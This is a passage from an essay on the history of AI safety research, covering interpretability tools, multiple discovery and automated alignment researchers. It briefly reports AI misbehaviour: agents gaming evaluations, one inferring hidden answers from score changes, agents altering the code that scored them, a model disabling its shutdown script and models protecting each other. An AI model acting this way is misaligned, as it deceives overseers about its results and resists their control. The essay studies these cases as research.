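Bau's group then worked on the problem of model size. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on specialized chips, far more than most university groups have. In May 2024, Northeastern University (2024) announced a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large models loaded on shared computers. A researcher writes an experiment with the group's library, nnsight, and sends it to the service, which runs it and returns only the requested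 numbers. NDIF counts 32 papers that have used its resources, and its developers released a new version of nnsight in November 2026. *eDIF* (2025) set out to build a compatible service in Europe, which had no equivalent.

Other suppliers concentrated on sparse autoencoders. SAELens, by Joseph Bloom and colleagues, is software for training them. Neuronpedia, which Bloom and Johnny Lin announced in March 2024, is a website where people can look up a feature and see what activates it. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a set of ready-made autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models that covers every layer of the two smaller ones. They explained that the cost of training a full set was holding back research outside industry. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* for the Gemma 3 models, although its researchers had given autoencoders lower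 priority earlier that year.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) introduced a program that graphs the features that led a model to its answer. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the program as members of the company's fellowship programme, and the non-profit Decode Research added it to Neuronpedia. For Gemma, the program uses transcoders from the Gemma Scope project. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates the computation in part of a layer instead of reconstructing the layer's activations.

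| Tool | Released | Builder or main funder | What outsiders can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcon | December 2021 | Anthropic | A description of the design |
| TransformerLens | 2022 | Neel Nanda, later donors through Manifund | Software and tutorials |
| pyvene | March 2024 | Researchers mainly at Stanford | Software |
| Neuronpedia | Announced March 2024 | Johnny Lin, now at Decode Research | A website for exploring features |
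| SAELens | 2024 | Joseph Bloom and colleagues | Software for training autoencoders |
| nnsight and NDIF | July 2024 (paper) | Northeastern University, with NSF money | Software and free access to large models |
| Gemma Scope | July 2024, second version December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Trained autoencoders |
| Circuit tracer | May 2025 | Anthropic, with Decode Research | Software and a web interface |

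Researchers have also built public benchmarks, which matter because the correct explanation of a real network isn't known in advance. SAEBench scores autoencoders on several tasks, and MIB scores methods for finding the parts of a network that perform a task. More than one group builds benchmarks, too. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a newer toolkit, cites both MIB and InterpBench, which tests the same kind of method on partly artificial transformers.

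### Would others have built them?

The number of libraries available suggests that this kind of software is easy to replace. In 2024 Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching in four of them (baukit, pyvene, TransformerLens and nnsight). On Llama 3.1 8B, each took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds, and the researchers concluded that people running models on their own machines should choose mainly by convenience and features. *Interpreto* (2025) lists four libraries just for training autoencoders and similar models. When Meyer announced the removal of TransformerLens's new autoencoder code in *TransformerLens 2.0*, he directed users to SAELens. New libraries, including *MURANO* (2026), were still appearing in the summer of 2026.

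Technical advantages also disappear quickly. *vLLM-Lens*, a tool released in 2026 through a UK government code repository, was 10.6 times faster than the comparable version of nnsight and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens in its developers' tests. But in their provisional test, a version of nnsight already in development was just as fast as vLLM-Lens on one chip, though 1.9 times slower on four.

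However, most of these libraries came after TransformerLens, and several of their builders set out to fix its faults. They show how easy it is to build such a library once people know what it should do, but they are weak evidence about who would have built the first good one. Baukit is better evidence, because it came out in the same year and Bau had been studying the insides of networks since at least 2017. Without TransformerLens, researchers would therefore have had some public toolkit in 2022, and probably a more complete one by 2024. But they might have waited a year or two longer for a library that beginners could learn easily, with a course built around it, at a time when many people were entering the field.

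A different argument is that public infrastructure is hard to replace even when the software is easy to write. A laboratory gets the full benefit of an internal tool without releasing it, while documentation, support and updates for outside users cost money and mostly help others. Garcon fits this argument well. Its builders published a description but not the code, and one of them had to start again after leaving.

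Anthropic also could not have turned Garcon into a public service just by deciding to share it, because Garcon runs whatever Python code a user sends. Colleagues can trust each other with that, but a service open to strangers can't allow it. Bau's group therefore designed nnsight to send each experiment as a graph of permitted operations. NDIF can then run several people's experiments on one shared copy of a model without letting any of them alter it for the others. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this graph, which Anthropic did not need, their core innovation.

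For large models, public tools lagged well behind private ones. Anthropic had Garcon by December 2021. When the NSF announced the NDIF grant almost two and a half years later, it described access to the internal computations of leading language models as unavailable in academia. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. They found that limited access had led some researchers to drop whole lines of work, including attempts to understand behaviour that only the most capable systems show. Interpretability was among the most demanding fields, because it often requires both reading and changing a model's internals. NDIF cannot meet that need for proprietary models such as Claude, because their developers keep the parameters secret.

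But various organizations will pay for public tools. Since 2024, a science agency, several universities, two AI companies and a government body have all supplied some. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers from five organizations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the start-up Goodfire, worked together to reproduce and extend circuit tracing, so by then the method did not depend on one company.

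Whether someone else would have supplied a tool depends more on how much it costs to make than on whether it is public. One person could write the first version of TransformerLens. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind had to store about 110 petabytes of data and train more than a trillion parameters, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. Far fewer organizations could have paid for that, and even fewer would have released the result for free.

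There may also be a shortage of people who know what to build. In 2026 a contributor to TransformerLens started a survey asking AI safety researchers which open-source tools they wished existed. The contributor reasoned that many students and young professionals are eager to write useful software, but can't tell what researchers need without being deeply involved in a field. If so, the scarce contribution is noticing which tool is missing. The history of TransformerLens supports this: Nanda knew what was missing because he had used Garcon.

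### Keeping a library working

A software library, unlike a theorem, needs upkeep because the software it depends on keeps changing. In 2025 Hugging Face changed Llama and Qwen layers to return their activations directly instead of in a tuple (a kind of list). Code that still took the first item could then get the activations for only the first sentence in a batch, with no error message. Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Dumas's own library, nnterp, caught it on the first day because it runs checks whenever it loads a model.

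TransformerLens used to contain its own version of every type of model it supported, so that the same experiment would run on all of them. Developers had to rewrite each new type by hand, and any difference from the original could introduce errors. Larson (2026) recalls in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support for new models fell behind the field and requests piled up. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the original models and puts a common interface around them, much as nnterp does. It supports 48 types of model, up from about two dozen when version 2.0 came out.

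This redesign took more than a year and cost very little. The 2025 appeal on Manifund was for $10,000 to pay the maintainer, Bryce Meyer, for two months and $3,000 for an assistant. The full goal of $30,000 would have covered the rest of the year. The NDIF grant is 300 times that goal, though it also pays for a shared service and training. Nanda suggested that Meyer apply and funded the first two months, and noted that several of Nanda's own projects would benefit. Hundreds of projects depend on the library, but it still relied partly on its creator, Nanda, to find money for its upkeep, years after Nanda had stopped working on it.

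Meyer later had to step back, and Jonah Larson took over as the main maintainer in February 2026. Both are professional software engineers, and Larson first heard of TransformerLens from Meyer when they worked together elsewhere. Many engineers have their skills, so a maintainer should be easy to replace if somebody is willing to pay and someone can hand over the details, but neither is guaranteed. If Meyer had left without a successor, the library would still have been available, but it would have supported a shrinking share of the models its users wanted to study.

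Maintainers also get little of the credit that researchers depend on. The recommended citation for TransformerLens, dated 2022, names Nanda and Bloom but not Meyer, who did much of the design for version 3.0, or Larson, who finished it. A researcher who needs publications to get the next job would do better to start a new library and write a paper about it than to repair an old one. This may partly explain why there are so many similar libraries.

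### What the tools make easy

When a library makes one kind of experiment easy, people do more of it, whether or not it is the most useful kind. The best-documented case is the size of the models researchers study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded how the largest open model in each scored on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied only models that scored below 40 percent, when guessing would score about 25 percent. Much better open models were available by then, so the team suggested that engineering difficulties were partly responsible.

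That is an inference, and there are other explanations. Small models are cheap to run, and a scientist may reasonably start with a simple case. Nanda told newcomers that they didn't need large models, and wrote a library that suited small ones. The survey can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the advice or the cost of computing. But Bucknall and Trager's interviews make it more plausible that practical access shaped the choice, since researchers told them it had.

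Researchers who study only small models will miss any behaviour that appears only in large ones. vLLM-Lens cites 2026 research by Read and colleagues, who found that GLM-5, a model with about 750 billion parameters, gamed its evaluations, and that Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, was aware of being evaluated. They did not find the same in smaller models. The developers built vLLM-Lens partly because other tools either didn't support models of this size or were far too slow.

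Their tool also makes some questions easier to study than others, because it currently reads and changes only the residual stream, which the layers share. A researcher who wanted to check Cammarata's claims about single neurons in the largest open models would first have to extend the tool.

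## Comparing the cases: which contributions others would have made

The six cases run from 2008 to 2026 and involve many of the same people. The table below lists when somebody noticed each problem, when somebody stated it precisely, and when others first had a shared test, dataset or tool for it. The figures in brackets are the years since the previous step. The last column is a judgement of how well the record shows what others would have done.

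| Case | Noticed | Stated | Equipped | Others who were near | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown problem | 2008 | 2015 (7) | 2017 (2) | Several people could have noticed it by 2008. Armstrong had part of the statement in 2010, and a Berkeley group published a narrower model in 2016. | Fair for noticing, weak for stating |
| Shutdown tests | 2008 | 2016, for learning agents (8) | 2017 (1), and 2025 for language models | Two other groups had small tests by 2017. At least three groups tested language models in mid-2025. | Good |
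| Scalable oversight | By 2016 | 2018 (2) | 2022 (4) | Two other proposals appeared in 2018, one with an author in common. An OpenAI group ran related experiments in 2022. | Fair for testing, weak for the rest |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | About 2016 | 2021 (5) | 2023 (2) | Many researchers had described similar problems. No rival to the worst-case statement has come to light. | Fair for noticing, weak for stating |
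| Superposition | 2020 | 2022 (2½) | 2022–23 (up to 1) | Redwood Research released a similar model three weeks later, and two groups built the same tool. | Good, though the groups were in contact |
| Interpretability software | By 2021 | Never formally | 2022 (1) | A smaller toolkit came out the same year, and two more libraries followed by 2024. | Good for small tools, weak for expensive ones |

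In four of the six cases, the average wait was about four years between noticing and stating the problem, and about two years between stating and equipping it. These averages exclude the shutdown tests, which address the same problem as the first row, and the software, which never had a formal statement.

Formalization therefore looks like the slowest step. But the table omits the wait before anyone noticed a problem, because it is hard to say when that wait began. Wiener worried in 1960 about stopping machines in time, and Omohundro explained in 2008 why a machine would resist being stopped. If the explanation was within reach for all of those 48 years, a gap that long would have had less than a 1 percent chance at a constant discovery rate of 0.1 per year, so the true rate must have been lower. Yet by 2008 several people could have supplied the explanation. The rate probably rose, because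 hardly anyone in 1960 had a reason to think about how a goal-directed machine would treat its off switch, and by 2008 a small community did. How easily others could have made a discovery therefore depends on the year as well as the idea.

All six cases are also successes, chosen because later researchers remember them. The table leaves out people who noticed a real problem but couldn't interest anyone in it, as well as problems that nobody has noticed yet. These omissions probably make discovery look easier than it is.

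### Records of multiple discovery

Sociologists of science have long collected discoveries that several people made independently. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 of them and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on a single inventor. According to a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily (2025), the sociologist Robert Merton found more than 260 cases in 1961. Merton also proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiple, so that a discovery made by only one person is the exception that needs explaining (*Classics in Historiography of Science*). The legal scholar Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant new technologies were invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time.

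If this is right, somebody else would eventually have made every contribution in the table. But a list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that include both kinds, and multiple discoveries make up a small share. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. Assuming that people were halfway through on average, Clancy puts the risk of being beaten at about 2.5 percent per project. Disputes over who invented something first affected at most 0.02 percent of successful US patent applications.

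Clancy then asks how long the world would wait if the first team gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes the result is 2 to 3 percent a year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. At 10 percent a year, that chance drops to 12 percent. The higher rate seems more realistic for ideas that look important in advance, because they attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. This difference in popularity explains how Lemley and the patent records can both be right, since Lemley's surveys cover only significant technologies.

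Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. This is good evidence that discovery is the hardest contribution to replace, because a problem nobody recognizes can't look important in advance.

However, most of these studies counted finished results, such as protein structures, papers and patents, in fields where people already agreed on the questions. A study of evolutionary medicine comes closest to the earlier steps. It looked for technical words new to the field, which usually meant that somebody had seen a use for a concept from another discipline. Of 3,488 new words that caught on, 197 (5.6 percent) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks the true share is closer to 2 or 3 percent, because the same author may have used a word in two papers.

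Two formalizations in the table were borrowings of this kind. The debate proposal applied complexity theory to training, and the model of superposition is closely related to compressed sensing. Similar proposals appeared within months. If the figures from evolutionary medicine carried over, a second person would typically have taken decades to make the same connection. The difference is probably both because these ideas looked unusually promising and because a small community that talks constantly produces near-duplicates that are not really independent.

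Merton (1963) also qualifies his theory in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He points out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody can say how many scientists of what ability it would take to make a discovery likely within a given time. If funders support only one team per problem to avoid duplication, a discovery may no longer be inevitable.

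Merton thought that others would eventually have made each of a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a group of people to make them all. Paul Christiano helped write the paper that named scalable oversight, co-wrote the debate proposal, helped document debate's main flaw and founded the group that stated the latent-knowledge problem. Someone else might have made any one of these contributions, but a field with a few dozen researchers may not have had enough people to make all four.

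### Looking for problems that nobody recognizes

The argument for discovery is that employers and funders have little reason to pay for it. A researcher can't promise to find a problem nobody has noticed, and a reviewer can't judge in advance whether it will matter. Companies look for failures that annoy their customers, and academics look for questions their colleagues already find interesting. As Nielsen observed of physics, training and rewards favour people who solve known problems. Looking for unrecognized dangers may therefore be nobody's job, even in a field with many clever people.

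Outsiders also tend to assume that somebody is looking for problems. A journalist who dismissed worries about AI in 2015 later said they had assumed that if the danger were real, computer scientists would have issued joint warnings, and banks and insurers would have been preparing for a shock. The journalist now thinks these institutions are worse at predicting, or have less reason to try, than it had seemed.

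A little work can produce new ideas in a subject that few people have studied. *Novelty Requires Explanation* (2018) gives the example of test-case reduction, which means shrinking an input that makes a program fail until only the essential part is left. Its writer estimates having done perhaps 1 to 5 percent of all the work ever done on the subject, so finding something new was no great surprise. The essay adds that in such neglected areas, interesting other people in an idea may be harder than having it.

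The table supports this argument less than one might expect, because the first observation seems to have been the easy part for the shutdown problem, latent knowledge and superposition.

The discoveries that look harder to replace came later, and several came from people who were trying to do something else. Soares and colleagues were writing down requirements for an agent that doesn't resist shutdown when they found the danger of an agent that provokes its own shutdown. Barnes and Christiano ran debates and learned from them how common obfuscated arguments were. Dawn Song's group built a test for models protecting each other and then reported that behavior. Cammarata's explanation of the neuron for cats and cars took more than six years to appear because people already had an explanation they liked. People may notice a broad worry quickly but take longer to see what is wrong with the usual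 way of thinking about it.

### Dai's argument for making problems legible

In November 2025 Wei Dai proposed a further reason to work on neglected problems. Dai assumes that company leaders and officials are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while a safety problem they understand remains unsolved, but may well go ahead despite one they don't understand. Solving the problems they understand therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones.

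For example, suppose a company will release a powerful system once it has solved every problem its leaders understand, which will take six years. Another problem, which the leaders do not understand, will take eight years to solve, so the system will be in use for two years with that problem unsolved. If extra researchers help solve the understood problems in four years, this dangerous period doubles to four years. If somebody instead explains the obscure problem to the leaders, they will delay the release until it is solved in year eight, and there will be no dangerous period.

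On this view, making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Dai also ranks it above trying to solve the problem directly, because a problem that few people understand is unlikely to be solved, and companies are unlikely to adopt a solution to a danger they don't see. Problems that leaders can't recognize are often obscure to researchers and funders too, so few people are likely to be working on them.

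Several readers replied that leaders don't wait. One pointed out that about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot Grok, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if they knew it had a 20 percent chance of catastrophic safety problems. In the example, if the company will release its system in year six whatever happens, explaining the obscure problem won't delay the release, but solving the understood problems will at least make it safer. Dai's ranking therefore depends on whether particular leaders would wait, which may differ between companies and problems.

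Dai raised another objection by restating Christiano's argument that some legible problems are steps towards obscure ones. Getting today's models to do what people want is easy to recognize as a problem, and the knowledge gained from it may be necessary for supervising systems that people can't check. Dai accepted that this was possible but asked whether some more obscure problems would still be safer and more valuable to work on. Another reader thought that progress on legible problems often makes the obscure ones worse, and gave training on human feedback as the main example. The history of scalable oversight gives some support to both sides. Researchers learned a lot by training models on people's approval, including that this training teaches models to produce work that only looks right.

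Another reader doubted that obscure problems tend to be important. If people have discussed a problem for years without finding a clear story in which it leads to catastrophe, perhaps there isn't one. The reader suggested recording how many hours people had spent trying to write such a story for each problem. This resembles Christiano's method of looking for stories of failure, but with the opposite default, since here a problem is dismissed if nobody finds a story. The record would be useful, though failing to find a story in a few hours would show little about a difficult philosophical problem.

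Dai's experience shows that discoveries can be hard to replace and still have little effect. He later listed the problems he had tried to make legible over the years. When asked who outside MIRI's immediate circle had made progress on them, he could think of only a few people. He said he aimed to make decision-makers aware of the problems rather than to speed up solutions, but he also said the main weakness of this approach was its limited reach beyond one forum.

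The argument may itself be a neglected discovery. A moderator of the forum called it simple and obvious but had never heard it before. After many readers had endorsed it and nobody had pointed to an earlier version, Dai was struck that the field had taken two or three decades to write it down. But Dai suspected that an earlier version existed, and asking the readers of one forum is not a thorough search. One reader compared the delay with the long wait for backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, after a famous criticism of early networks in 1969. Another replied that historians now date the method to 1970, a year after the criticism. It took another twelve years to reach the people who needed it.

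All three kinds of contribution can also affect how legible a problem is. A precise statement can make a problem clear to mathematicians but leave everyone else puzzled, as MIRI found when it described the shutdown problem to grantmakers. A recording of a model disabling its own shutdown script needs much less explanation. If Dai is right about the value of legibility, some of the most useful contributions may be tests and demonstrations, which are among the easiest in the table to replace.

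### People who can turn a worry into mathematics

Few people are in a position to formalize a safety problem, because it takes both the skill to state an informal worry exactly and the willingness to risk looking foolish by taking it seriously before it has any standing as a research problem. Most people who have the worry couldn't write the theorem, and those who could usually have plenty of well-posed problems to choose from, which their colleagues will respect them for solving.

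Formal verification illustrates the shortage. Computer scientists have good methods for proving that a program meets a specification, and many have tried to extend them to neural networks. But one alignment researcher pointed out that nobody has a specification for "doesn't manipulate us", or even for recognizing a kitten. Until somebody writes one, there is nothing to prove. Very few people are trying to write such specifications, although many can supply the methods.

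The theory of multiple discovery has a similar history. People noticed the phenomenon repeatedly for centuries before anyone worked out how to measure it. Merton traces the theory's main ingredients to Francis Bacon, some 350 years earlier, and lists historians, inventors, lawyers, Marxists and their opponents among the people who had since noticed the same thing. Yet the idea seemed "permanently condemned to repetition without extension". Ogburn and Thomas published their list in 1922, and forty years later hardly anybody had studied the subject systematically. Merton blamed the discomfort that scientists feel about disputes over who was first.

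The first and fourth rows of the table fit this pattern best. In both cases the statement took years to appear, but outsiders could quickly suggest solutions once it had.

Two of the formalizations had close rivals, and both addressed problems similar to ones that technically skilled people already worked on. Interpretability researchers saw confusing neurons every day, and anyone training a model on human judgements had to worry about whether the judges were reliable. The shutdown problem, by contrast, concerned machines that did not exist. The formalizations that are hardest to replace seem to be those of problems that no current system displays.

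This conclusion depends on what counts as the same contribution. Social scientists have argued for decades over where to draw the line, according to an INSEAD Knowledge article about "idea twins", because two people can have the same idea but reach it or word it differently. If the Berkeley off-switch game counts as a twin of the 2015 list, the list arrived only about a year early. But the game has no counterpart to the list's requirement about successors. If that rules it out, no twin has appeared, and the list could have taken much longer to come from someone else.

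The lack of rivals may also reflect the size of the field more than the difficulty of the work. Very few people were trying to formalize corrigibility in 2015. If a funder had paid twenty mathematicians to work only on this, someone might have written a comparable list within a year. A contribution can be hard to replace because the work is difficult or because nobody else is trying, and a funder can only change whether others try.

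### Work that mostly benefits others

Infrastructure has the clearest incentive problem of the three. Somebody who builds a dataset or maintains a library does all the work, but most of the benefit goes to strangers, including competitors. Journals and hiring committees give more credit for a new result than for keeping an old tool working. Each researcher would therefore prefer to leave this work to somebody else. One alignment researcher who surveyed the gaps noticed too little investment in public, high-quality datasets and in the tools for preparing them. The researcher also wrote that many people release open-source learning algorithms, but almost nobody releases reward functions meant to capture the details of human needs, laws or morality.

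Biologists have measured the value of such shared resources. Scientists who study cells need living samples of the cells that earlier scientists used. They can ask the original laboratory, but it may refuse, lose the sample or send the wrong one. In the 1970s, dozens of widely used cell lines turned out to be contaminated with a vigorous line called HeLa, which cast doubt on years of cancer research. Public collections check samples, preserve them and send them to anyone who asks.

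A simple comparison would exaggerate what these collections achieve, because they tend to take in samples that were important already. In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2011) avoided this problem by studying three specialized sets of samples that had moved into the American Type Culture Collection, the largest such collection in the world, for reasons unrelated to their scientific value. Two moved because their institutes were short of money and the third because the scientist in charge changed jobs. They identified 108 articles that had first described samples in these sets, paired each with a similar article from the same journal and year, and compared citations before and after the move.

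The articles about the samples received more than three times as many citations as the others, but much of this difference was due to their greater importance. The 2010 manuscript estimates that the move itself raised citations by 57 to 135 percent, depending on the statistical model. The increase was about 40 percent in the first years and more than 125 percent after ten. It was larger for articles from less prestigious journals, perhaps because other scientists had more reason to want those samples checked. Related articles by the same authors also gained citations, so scientists had not merely switched from citing one article to another.

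The samples had been available on request before the move, so the benefit came from checking them, keeping them safe and making them easy to get, rather than from creating them. The original owners had little reliable support, and two of the three sets changed hands for lack of money. The maintainers of TransformerLens had a similar problem.

However, the study measures how useful shared infrastructure is, not whether someone else would have supplied it. If the American Type Culture Collection had turned the samples down, another collection might have accepted them within the year. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. Cells are harder to share than software, which anyone can copy for free, so an interpretability library might have a smaller effect, or it might have a larger one because more people can use it.

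For most of the infrastructure in the table, others were close to supplying something similar, so the incentive problem evidently didn't stop people from building first versions. Many needed the tool for their own research and could publish a paper about it, which gave them enough reason to build it. But maintenance rarely leads to a paper, and few organizations can afford the most expensive tools. The argument that infrastructure is hard to replace therefore applies much better to maintaining tools, and to building expensive ones, than to inventing them.

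### How much universities would have supplied anyway

All of these estimates depend on who counts as a possible supplier. A few hundred people at most described themselves as AI safety researchers around 2020, but tens of thousands of academics worked on AI. A rough model from that period tried to estimate how much the academics contributed without meaning to. It started with between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists and multiplied by the share of their work relevant to advanced AI:

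relevant share = (capabilities work × its overlap with short-term safety + short-term safety work) × the part of short-term safety that helps in the long term.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of academic work is on capabilities, that 5 percent of that overlaps with short-term safety, and that another 2 percent of academic work is on short-term safety itself. If a tenth of this short-term safety work helps in the long term, that is 0.6 percent of academic work, or 540 of 90,000 academics. In the model, this work is 80 percent less effective than dedicated research, so it is equivalent to 108 dedicated researchers, or 11 if only a hundredth of the short-term work helps in the long term. For comparison, 94 people had posted on the main alignment forum since late 2018, 37 of them full-time researchers.

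The model's author concluded that academia probably contributed about as much as the dedicated groups, and expected its share to grow. Commercial incentives should help too. A company can't sell a cleaning robot that throws out valuables because they are dusty, so it has to find a way to give the robot the right goals. An engineer who installed AI models in hospitals reported that every company trying to use machine learning struggles with unfamiliar data and has strong commercial reasons to address the problem.

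A leading safety researcher thought there was roughly a 30 percent chance that the author was about right, and guessed that dedicated groups had done about 70 percent of the work by value. The researcher argued that the core problems need people who are deliberately trying to solve them, and that work with other aims rarely helps much. The author had listed nine relevant academic contributions from two decades, and two from dedicated groups in a single year that seemed more important. Another reader couldn't say whether work done without the long-term danger in mind was 10 percent less useful or 98 percent less. Counting papers doesn't settle the matter either, since the same engineer estimated that more than 90 percent of academic work on explaining AI systems had very little value for understanding their mechanisms.

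The six cases suggest that without the dedicated groups, academia would probably still have produced most of the mathematics and tools, but might have left some of the problems unstated for much longer. Universities supplied the off-switch game, the stories used in most early debates, the first work on linear superposition, several interpretability libraries and the service for running large models. University theorists also repaired and improved the proofs about debate. Universities contributed much less to the first statements of the shutdown and latent-knowledge problems. Sanjeev Arora's group came close to a central idea about neural networks but was studying word meanings.

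A large and able community can miss things for decades. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians made advances in probability that Americans barely knew about. Clancy quotes the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had spent twenty years stuck on a problem and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, it turned out that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematics had plenty of talent but lacked a group of people with that particular interest.

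Neglecting an approach matters less when another can replace it. Debate and amplification are both ways of judging work that people can't check, so the field could probably do without one of them. A contribution that looks irreplaceable may therefore have had a good substitute, even if nobody else would have made the same one. But making systems more reliable in unfamiliar conditions wouldn't make up for their having the wrong goals.

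### Dependence between the kinds, and differences in value

The three kinds of contribution often rely on each other, which comparing them separately can hide. Thornley and Nayebi needed the 2015 list, so a delay to it would probably have delayed them too. The researchers who tested language models in 2025 could have done without the list, because they needed only a shutdown script and some maths questions. Experiments and formal work both led to discoveries, so a funder who paid only for discovery would probably get fewer of them. The cases show no fixed order in which a delay to one kind of work holds up the others.

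A contribution's effect depends on both its value and how long the field would have waited for someone else to make it. Suppose a precise definition is worth one unit a year to the field, and nobody else would have written it for ten years. A test is worth thirty units a year, but another group would have released it six months later. The definition gains the field ten units and the test fifteen, even though a replacement for the test would have arrived twenty times sooner. The comparison could go the other way if the definition made several later tests possible. The definition could also be worth less than ten units if it steered people towards the wrong question, as Thorstad thinks the shutdown button did, and a later author would have chosen a better one.

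## Whether AI systems can now supply each kind

The comparison so far covers only the people who might have made each contribution. By late 2026 AI systems were also doing much of the everyday work of research, and once a system can do a job, a company can run hundreds of copies of it. Work that only a few people could do may therefore become easy to replace. But most of the evidence comes from systems solving problems that people had already noticed and stated, which doesn't show that the systems could have found those problems themselves.

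### Code, tools and tests

AI systems now write most of the software at some of the companies that build them. A Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), says Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

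Research has sped up much less. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the speed had doubled. One likely reason is that coding is only part of research. Suppose coding takes up 40 percent of the time on a project. If AI makes the coding 45 times faster and changes nothing else, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times as fast.

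Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

Anthropic compares Claude's progress to a career. New employees carry out tasks someone else has specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and choose how to reach it, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Building a tool mostly takes the skills of the first two stages. Someone who knew which tool was missing, as Neel Nanda did before writing TransformerLens, could now get a first version written much faster, but would still need that knowledge.

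Agents also have to use the tools, and they have struggled with obscure ones. In 2025, researchers tested coding agents on interpretability software. The agents made small mistakes with PyTorch, such as supplying an argument that some versions lack. They misunderstood how specialized libraries worked as a whole, and they kept misusing nnsight even when they had working examples. Models from late 2026 are much better, but any new tool starts with few examples for a model to learn from.

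The same group noticed that agents fixing an unrelated error sometimes altered the code that scored their work. This could produce a falsely high score without any intent to cheat. Somebody therefore has to decide which files an agent may change and check that the test still measures what it should.

Cheap labour should help most with maintenance, because an agent can rerun a library's checks whenever Hugging Face changes something. A maintainer still has to take responsibility for accepting the repairs. Labour alone also doesn't give a university researcher access to a company's unreleased model, or the money for a project as large as Gemma Scope 2.

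### Research agents on a stated problem

In the clearest tests of AI systems as alignment researchers, people chose the problem and the score beforehand. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise a system more capable than themselves.

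The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method recovers. Suppose the weak model is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model reaches 80 percent when trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75 percent when trained on the weak model's answers instead, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 points, and its score is 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings without a prescribed workflow. One method that scored 0.93 started from a technique Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, which searches a model's internal activity for a pattern of truth.

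The results did not always carry over to other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and worsened results on code. The researchers found no significant improvement when they tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production system.

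The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. A server held the correct answers and returned only an overall score. An agent could change its answer to one question, resubmit everything, and work out the right answer from whether the score rose. In the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The agents exposed faults in the test that its designers had missed, but it was the designers who recognized them as faults.

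In a later Anthropic experiment, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It repeatedly searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model and tested it. On deception, its methods closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on average. Six experienced safety researchers proposed methods that closed 20 percent on average, but Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, so Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct contest.

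The agents' best methods also worked on unseen tests and on larger models. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not been through most of the company's alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

Claude mostly refined ideas that people had already published. On sycophancy, 98 percent of its proposals used a single known technique. Anthropic also notes that some failures are too rare or too recent for anyone to have built a benchmark, and an agent that works by raising a benchmark score can't start on those. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck. An agent can write most of the code for an evaluation, but deciding what the evaluation should count as success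 is formalization.

### Proofs and definitions

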